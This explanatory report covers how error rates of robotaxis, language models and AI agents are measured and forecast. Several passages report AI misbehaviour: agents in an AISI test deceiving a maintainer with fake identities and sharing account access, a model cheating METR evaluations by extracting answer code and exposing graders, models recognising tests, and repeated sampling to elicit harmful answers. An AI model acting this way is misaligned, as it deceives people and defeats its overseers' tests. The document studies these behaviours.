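Waymo groups all its software versions together because splitting the miles would leave too few for each. It had driven 170.7 million miles in four cities by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Comparing this with the June figures for the same cities gives about 15 million miles a month. An update that doubled the rate of injury crashes would raise their number from about 10 a month to 20, which Waymo would probably notice within weeks from crashes alone. Crashes with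 a serious injury or a death happen about once in six months, so it could take years to notice that their rate had doubled.

### What made the measurement possible

Robotaxis have a fairly narrow job, and most people agree on what a crash is. The operator usually finds out when one happens, because the car's sensors record it and other people are often involved. Federal rules also require operators to report crashes, so researchers don't have to rely on each company to choose which ones to publish.

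Even so, researchers can calculate a rate only for Waymo. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had 41 possibly police-reportable crashes in driverless operation, and Waymo had 64. Operators don't have to publish their mileage, and Cruise did not release figures that researchers could use, so nobody outside the company can say whose cars crashed more often per mile. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Companies with poor records have less reason to publish their mileage, so Waymo's results may be better than those of driverless cars in general. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require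 monthly mileage from every operator, broken down by location and by whether a human was supervising.

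## How are the error rates of language models and agents measured?

Robotaxi operators have to report their crashes, but there is no similar count of how often language models get a drug dose wrong or AI agents refund the wrong customer. Most published error rates for these systems come from evaluations, in which testers give a model a fixed set of tasks and count its failures. Evaluations are cheap and other people can repeat them, but the error rate on a test may be quite different from the error rate in everyday use.

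### From a set of tasks to a score

To measure the hospital's rate of dose errors, testers might collect 400 doctors' letters and write instructions for a model to summarise them. They also choose the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and returns the tools' results to it. They run the model on every letter, and a grader compares each dose with an answer key. The grader can be a person, an ordinary program or a second language model. If 20 of the 400 summaries contain a wrong dose, the measured error rate is 5%.

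Any of these choices can change the result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments, with one harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, lists the choice of tasks, their mix of difficulties and the judge among the things that can change which agent ranks highest. An error rate therefore describes a model together with its harness, instructions and grader.

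A measured error rate depends most on which tasks are tested. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, November 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional work in fields such as chip design and law, on which the best model scored 12%. Benchmark makers usually choose tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart, so this score doesn't mean the model fails at 88% of what people ask it to do.

### The margin of error

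Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from a much larger, imaginary population of questions. If a model gets a share e of n independent questions wrong, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(e(1 − e)/n),

and the 95% confidence interval is roughly e ± 1.96 × SE. For the hospital, e is 0.05 and n is 400, so the standard error is 1.1 percentage points and the interval is about 2.9% to 7.1%. Halving its width would take four times as many letters.

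Many well-known benchmarks are small. HumanEval, a test of programming, has 164 questions, so a model that fails 15% of them has a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 20% for its error rate. Two models that differ by three percentage points on it may be equally good.

Questions often come in groups, and then the formula gives too narrow an interval. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so those answers are not independent. Miller corrects for this by adding the products of the deviations within each group:

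SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ),

where s is the score on a question, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If the answers within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

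On DROP, a reading test, the correction made the standard error 3.05 times larger for an Anthropic model, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The factor was 1.88 for a mathematics test that repeats each question in ten languages and 1.10 for another reading test, so it has to be calculated from each test's data.

A model may also answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for these calculations, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Testers can reduce this variation by running each question K times and averaging. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the model always gets right to ones it always gets wrong. The variance of the average score is then

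(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / n.

Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Even unlimited runs would cut it by only two thirds, because a variance of 1/12 comes from the choice of questions. After a few runs, new questions are usually a better use of the budget.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make a model give nearly the same answer every time, unless users will run the model that way, because doing so can change the score. On a true-or-false question, the model would always give whichever answer is more likely at normal temperature, so a 60% chance of being right would become 100% and a 40% chance would become zero. In one of Miller's examples, this alone raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

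### When the answer key is wrong

None of these intervals account for grading mistakes. For example, τ-bench tests agents on simulated customer service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier check that found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions, so they used only the other 26. Agents' accuracy was significantly higher on these, and their stated confidence matched their results better, because confident, correct answers had been marked wrong under the faulty key.

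Faulty tasks distort measured error rates more as models improve. If 5% of the answer keys reject correct answers, a model that fails 40% of the time will appear to fail 43% of the time, which is a small error. But a model that fails 1% of the time will appear to fail about 6% of the time, and most of its recorded failures will be correct answers marked wrong.

Removing bad tasks leaves a smaller sample, which makes the estimated error rate less precise. With 26 tasks, an agent that fails one in five has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval would be about 5% to 35%.

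### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents on a cyber security challenge in a simulated network. Some of the agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. One created fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* records unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%.

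With only ten events, the simple formula, which calculates the standard error from the observed rate, is inaccurate. It would give an interval of about 3.3% to 13.1%. The Wilson interval instead calculates the standard error from each possible true rate, and includes the rates for which ten events would be within 1.96 standard errors of the expected number. If the runs are independent, this interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%.

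The 122 runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge and telling them how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If this meant the 122 runs gave only as much information as 40 independent runs, the interval would be about 3% to 21%. The 40 is an illustration, because nobody has published an estimate of how much the runs depended on each other.

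The 8% also mixes seven models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate (95% interval if independent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11%–35%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5%–15%) |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% (0%–8%) |

The average rate is a poor estimate for any single model, as with the water company's old and new pumps. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the headline figure might have been nearer 21%.

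The testing conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access. It hadn't told them to stay off the rest of the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to solve the challenge. Agents did the same in some runs with the right instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. The rate leaves out nearly all ordinary use, in which the filters are on and people ask for help with emails or spreadsheets. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

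Selection also affects this rate, since people are calculating it because something went wrong in the evaluation. AISI says it had not seen these risks so clearly in its many earlier evaluations, so including those runs would probably lower the rate. It is now checking them for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

### Failing the same way twice

An average error rate doesn't show whether an agent always fails on the same few tasks or fails unpredictably on all of them. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields and turned them into 12 measures. They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant.

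| Dimension | How they tested it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low for all models, and often no better in larger ones |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with failing tools, but rewording still caused trouble for many |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were in their work | Newer models are better calibrated, but on GAIA no better at telling their successes from their failures |
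| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

One measure of how consistent an agent's outcomes are is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its five attempts at a task that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. The average score over all tasks is then combined with measures of robustness and predictability to give an overall score.

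That score improved slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, that they used only one harness for each, and that other reasonable measures could give different results.

An agent's consistency is different from its failure rate, so this finding does not mean that agents fail about as often as they did two years ago. Suppose agent A always solves 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, while agent B has a 95% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Agent A gets a perfect consistency score, and agent B gets 0.81 over many runs. But A fails eight times as often as B, so engineers who count failures per task would much prefer B.

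Consistency still helps people decide how to use an agent, because agent A's users can learn which tasks not to give it, while B's users have to check everything. Small failure rates also add up over repeated work. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task each time, it has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but only a 59% chance of succeeding all five times. The first figure matters to a programmer who can pick the best of five drafts, and the second to a company that lets the agent issue refunds without checking them.

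Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has a severity of 1, so four minor violations are as bad as one severe violation. That may be reasonable for wrong refunds, but a hospital would consider losing its patient records worse than any number of formatting mistakes.

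### Measuring agents by the length of the task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by how long a task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and their successful times set each task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

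P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(β · log₂(t/h))).

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β sets how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the agent has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can run on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

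Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of about 0.6, which makes this factor about 1.8. The curve therefore reaches an 80% chance of success, or odds of failure of 1 to 4, at about a fifth of the 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, similarly reports 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

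An agent with a long horizon can still have a high error rate on short tasks. With an average slope, an agent with a five-hour horizon would fail about 12% of half-hour tasks.

The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where running it again would help.

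### Does an agent have a half-life?

Engineers would like to know the chance of failure at each moment of a task, which they call the hazard rate. The simplest assumption is that it stays constant, as it does for a radioactive atom. An agent's success rate would then halve with every additional horizon's worth of work:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that he proposed a constant hazard rate as a starting assumption because it was simple and fitted the data reasonably well. This assumption is easy to check because it predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. If h is the 50% horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is 80% when t/h = log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32.

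On an earlier version of the task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, but the measured figure was 27 minutes. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, but even the low end would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes.

The result for one model could be due to chance, and the result for another agent is less clear. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so its 80% horizon should have been 52 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 32 minutes, but the interval around the 50% horizon was 75 to 350 minutes, which gives predictions from 24 to 113 minutes, a range that includes the measured figure.

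Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's assumption of a constant hazard on many models by fitting a Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the bathtub curve. The success rate on a task of length t is 2^(−(t/h)^k), where h is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, and k = 1 gives a constant hazard. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this as good evidence against his assumption. If k is below 1, agents fail more often on short tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts and less often on very long ones.

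Hamilton suggests that agents get better as a task goes on, because they overcome problems along the way. That may be true, but the data only show whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. Even if the hazard were constant within each task, the hard tasks would cause most of the failures at short lengths, and the combined curve for all tasks would flatten. GPT-5's results on tasks of similar length suggest that differences in difficulty are large.

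The Weibull curve doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5's results either. With k = 0.6, it predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but the measured horizon was 27 minutes. Ord expected an unusually low k to explain the difference, and was puzzled when the fitted value was similar to other agents'.

The choice of curve matters most to people who need very reliable agents. For an agent with a five-hour 50% horizon, the three curves give:

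| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 97 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 60 minutes | 90 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 45 minutes | 16 seconds |

Ord finds that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. Hamilton found that the two curves fit about equally well, each fitting better for seven models, so the data don't show which is right. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR (2026) had 228 tasks after enlarging its suite in January.

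METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If one task in 50 is impossible, for example, no agent can succeed on 99% of them. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend over time, since the 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends, but that wouldn't show how long the 99% horizon is now.

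### Eleven hours or 270

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it.

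Under METR's usual rule, these attempts count as failures, and the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (the upper end is more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

The 5-to-40-hour interval contains neither of the other two estimates, because it covers only sampling error under one scoring rule. The choice of rule also depends on what the estimate is for. Someone who wants a working program should count cheating as failure, because code that passes the test only by cheating is useless. Counting it that way calls for more caution if the concern is what the model could do if it tried, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

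The long horizons also rest on very few tasks, as only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, basing this on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the horizon.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure. Models remain weaker where the work needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks that need judgement are closer to much real work, but people have to grade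 them, so testers can't repeat them thousands of times.

### Tests and everyday work

Real work has a different operational profile from a benchmark. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check, whereas an employee's task often depends on earlier conversations and on what a colleague meant. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. They also did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when it used an automatic test.

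AI companies have recently published figures on their own staff's use of agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the commentator Ramez Naam used these figures to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

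These ratios probably exaggerate the difference in how often agents fail. Naam didn't compare the same tasks in testing and in use. He estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability, and he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear requests and broken tools. METR measures task length by timing people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures are in expert time, a tenfold correction would reduce the ratios to about three and four. That would still be a large difference, consistent in direction with METR's own results on messy tasks.

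A measured rate can also go out of date when the provider changes the model or when the software around it changes. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time for this reason. Testing the old and new versions on the same questions makes changes easier to detect, because both will probably find many of the same questions hard. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between two scores as

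√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the scores on each question. Suppose an update raises the hospital's dose errors from 5% to 8%. With a separate set of 400 letters for each version, the 95% interval for the increase is 3 ± 3.4 points, which includes no change at all. If both versions read the same letters and r is 0.5, the interval is 3 ± 2.4 points, and the hospital can be fairly sure that the new version is worse.

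### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pump, a language model might behave differently when it is being tested. It can tell that it is in a test from its prompt, the files it finds or an oddly convenient task. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will then measure a rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate, and more runs of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

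The error could also go the other way, if a model takes risks because it believes nothing in the exercise is real. AISI's incident involved real people, although the challenge was artificial. According to the technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it is unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought they were part of the exercise, the 8% may overstate how often it would knowingly deceive someone.

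Testers can check a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem, for signs that it has recognised a test. OpenAI gave METR access to this text for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR approves of OpenAI's policy of not training models against this text, because such training could teach them to conceal their intentions. Reading the chain of thought misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it.

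A falling rate of bad behaviour is hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly enough for people to catch it. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think tests before release can rule this out. Checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, including records of how the model behaves in the company's own work.

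## Can rare AI failures be predicted from ordinary tests?

Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A test of 10,000 queries will miss this failure 99% of the time. If users send 100 million queries a day, the failure will happen about 100 times a day. By the rule of three, a test of 10,000 queries with no failures only rules out rates above about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 dangerous answers a day at that volume.

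Developers have tried to predict rare failures by extrapolating from test queries that came close to failing, and by rerunning real conversations with a new model before releasing it. Reruns have predicted the rates of fairly common misbehaviour, usually to within a factor of two. Extrapolation can estimate the rates of rarer failures, but it is often wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Extrapolating from near misses

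A query that gets a safe answer may still have had a small chance of getting a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was safe, so it doesn't distinguish a query that would go wrong one time in 100 from one that would go wrong one time in a billion.

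Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. It is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million and −1.5 for 1 in 100. Let ψ(n) be the score that one query in n reaches. They assume that for large n

ln(1/n) = a · ψ(n) + b,

where a and b are constants. The highest scores then lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

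Suppose one test query in 100 has at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the dangerous answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has gone from −6 to −4, shrinking in size by a third. If the straight-line trend holds, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore have about a 1 in 460 chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the worst of 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance.

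To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with the actual results for 10,000 or more. The table compares the method's typical error, as a multiple of the true value, with that of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Error with the tail fit | Error with the bell curve |
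|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among all queries | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one failure across all queries | 19 times | 330 times |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If this covers the same forecasts as the table, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 2,500. Most of these probabilities were tiny, though, and the average error was under two percentage points. The tail fit underestimated the probability only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it tended to overestimate.

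Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer with the key information, forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. However, the failures in that experiment were common enough to count by sampling, which made large errors less likely.

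The method did worse with small test sets. The ten highest scores always span only a factor of ten in rank, for example from the top 1% to the top 0.1% of 1,000 queries, so one unusual query can tilt the line. In the example above, if the worst query in 1,000 had a 1 in 1,000 chance instead of 1 in 10,000, a line through the two points would predict a chance of about 1 in 6 for the worst of 100,000 queries, instead of 1 in 60. Fitting ten points reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

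### What justifies the straight line?

Engineers also extrapolate when they test parts that should last for years. In accelerated life testing, they run the parts in harsher conditions than normal use and calculate how long they would have lasted otherwise. Many electronic parts fail through slow chemical changes that heat speeds up. According to the Arrhenius equation, heating multiplies the speed of such a change by

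exp[(E/k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)],

where the temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy needed to start the change. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, 1,000 hours at 125°C age a chip as much as about 78,000 hours at 55°C, or nearly nine years. If E is really 0.6, the same test represents only about 42,000 hours.

The physics behind this calculation applies only to failures that heat accelerates. Baking a chip does little to help predict when vibration will crack a joint, and too much heat can cause failures that would never happen in normal use. Engineers therefore examine the failed parts to see whether they failed in the expected way.

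Jones and colleagues rely on a theorem rather than a physical law of this kind. According to the theorem, the highest values in large samples tend towards one of three families of curves under fairly general conditions. The straight line belongs to the Gumbel family. They chose this family by analogy with the way language models improve predictably with more training, and they present the analogy as intuition, not proof. The theorem doesn't specify how large a sample must be before the line becomes accurate.

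The best evidence for the line is that it fitted reasonably well where the researchers could check it, in deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than their tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million would be a factor of 100,000. They expect the method to extend that far, but in one application they found that it tended to overestimate, and that the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast.

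A more basic problem is that some failures give no warning in nearby queries. The booking program that crashes for patients born on 29 February has no chance of crashing for anyone else. If a test included no such patients, every elicitation probability would be zero, and no curve fitted to those probabilities could predict the crash. A language model might also have a fault that only one unusual kind of request triggers. The tail fit can help with failures that become gradually more likely from one query to the next, but a developer can't tell from the test scores alone whether all the important failures are like that.

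*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, describes the closest AI equivalent to heating a chip. They estimated how often rare failures occur in a small model by extrapolating from less safe versions of it, and they warn that the trend may not hold elsewhere.

### Probabilities too small to sample

In 2024 Wu and Hilton studied a simpler version of the problem. They estimated how likely small language models were to rank a particular token first when given random text from a precisely defined distribution. The probability could be as low as one in a billion. Small models take little compute to run, so researchers can find the true probability by running them on a huge number of inputs, then check whether a quicker method gives an accurate estimate.

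*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the flaws in the earlier methods. Some searched for inputs that produced the token and corrected for how unusual those inputs were. For the rarest tokens, they often found none and estimated the probability as zero. Another method split the model's internal state into two parts and combined parts from different runs, turning 1,000 runs into a million combinations. Like an AND gate calculation in a fault tree, this is valid only if the parts are independent. They often weren't, and the method tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

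Parulekar and Liu instead break a rare event into a series of more common steps. If each of nine steps has a 1 in 10 chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole event has a one-in-a-billion chance. Their method did better than the best older one on one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on a two-layer model. But when they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, the older method could score better because its estimates were usually too high. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release may reasonably prefer overestimates.

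These results are still far from a forecast for a commercial model, which has many more layers, writes answers hundreds of tokens long, and receives messages that follow no known distribution. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the work is worth continuing because such methods might estimate the chance of a catastrophe without anyone having to find an input that causes it. They could eventually help with faults like the leap-day crash, which no test query comes close to triggering.

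Researchers have made more practical progress on the narrower question of how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five openly available chat models. They matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that innocently rewording a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will answer harmfully when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

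### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's misbehaviour from records of conversations with an older model already in use. The researchers take past conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counts several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

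The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They revised the forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Fifteen of the 20 predictions were within a factor of two of the observed rate. The table includes some of the best and worst predictions, given as rates per 100,000 replies.

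| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting facts it had indicated were untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
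| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search, was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the real service. Many of the errors remained when they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, even though neither the model nor the users' requests had changed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

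They compared the replay forecasts with a test of difficult prompts, which had caused trouble in the past. Across all 27 cases, the replay correctly predicted whether the rate of disallowed content would rise or fall in 20, and the test of difficult prompts in 16. Among the 13 cases in which the rate changed by at least half, the replay was right in 12 and the difficult prompts in seven, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much.

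The replay had more difficulty beating the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was closer in eight of the 11 cases where rates changed substantially, but in only three of the other nine. The average therefore understates its usefulness, because a developer most needs a warning when a new model behaves differently.

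The predicted and observed figures could also agree and both be wrong, because the same grader produced both, and any kind of failure it misses is missing from both. The sample leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. One clear advantage of replayed conversations, though, is that models rarely recognise them as tests.

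Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations, so the team repeated the forecasts with 100,000 public ones from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI saw little reason to expect this to work, because people who volunteer their chats may avoid sensitive subjects and people now use AI differently. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Forecasts with that error can still separate common misbehaviour from rare, at least for a chat service similar to the one that supplied the data.

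AI agents are harder to replay because developers can't safely let an unreleased one act on live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had another model, with access to the original files and records, simulate what the agent's tools would return. A model trying to tell real runs from simulated ones did no better than chance. This shows the simulations look realistic, but the simulator could still get a rare but important tool response wrong.

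Replays are still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Even after GPT-5.4's release, when the team checked about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, it could rule out only those more common than about 1 in 35,000. At 100 million replies a day, a failure just below that rate would happen nearly 3,000 times a day.

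### When users look for failures

All these forecasts assume that the queries users send don't depend on whether the model fails. But some users try to make it fail, and their chance of succeeding depends on how hard they try. If a request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer each time, someone who asks once will almost certainly be refused, but someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

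Angell and colleagues tested models on 313 harmful requests. With one answer per request and randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. The safety ranking of models can also change with more answers, so the model that looks safer in a quick test may be worse against a persistent user.

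These shares may be too high, because an automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if none did. Olmo's 18% suggests that the judge made this error less often, at least for that model. The models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages don't apply to those.

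Persistent users may also adjust their queries based on the model's responses. Jones and colleagues note this possibility, but they tested only attackers who don't adapt. Suppose a fault affects one ordinary query in 100 million, or about one a day. If somebody posts a query online that triggers it every time, and 10,000 people try it the next day, the number of failures rises about 10,000-fold. In the formula for the probability of failure per demand, the attackers have changed P(x), the mix of queries, but not F(x), because the model is the same.

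Replaying old conversations captures some of this behaviour, since past users included attackers. But those attackers were responding to the old model's refusals, and the new model may refuse different things. A developer may also block the accounts of attackers who keep trying, which lowers the observed rate without making the model safer for someone who gets past the block.

Safes, too, have no useful failure rate per day, so testing laboratories rate them by how many minutes an expert with specified tools needs to break in. An AI developer could similarly report how many hours of work skilled testers needed to find a serious failure. To estimate failures per year from that figure, the developer would also have to predict how many people will try to cause such a failure and for how long. Past traffic is a poor guide if the new model can do something dangerous that the old one couldn't,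 because more people may then think it worth trying.

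## Which past cases should a new AI system be compared with?

A new system has no failure record, so forecasters often start from the records of similar systems. They call these past cases a reference class. The base rate is how often failures happened in that class. Any new system belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates can differ greatly.

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a new rocket is to fail on its first flight. Benjamin and colleagues cite 390 failures in 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or 9%, and five failures in the Thor rocket's ten first-year launches, or 50%. Using the second figure makes the insurer's expected loss more than five times as high.

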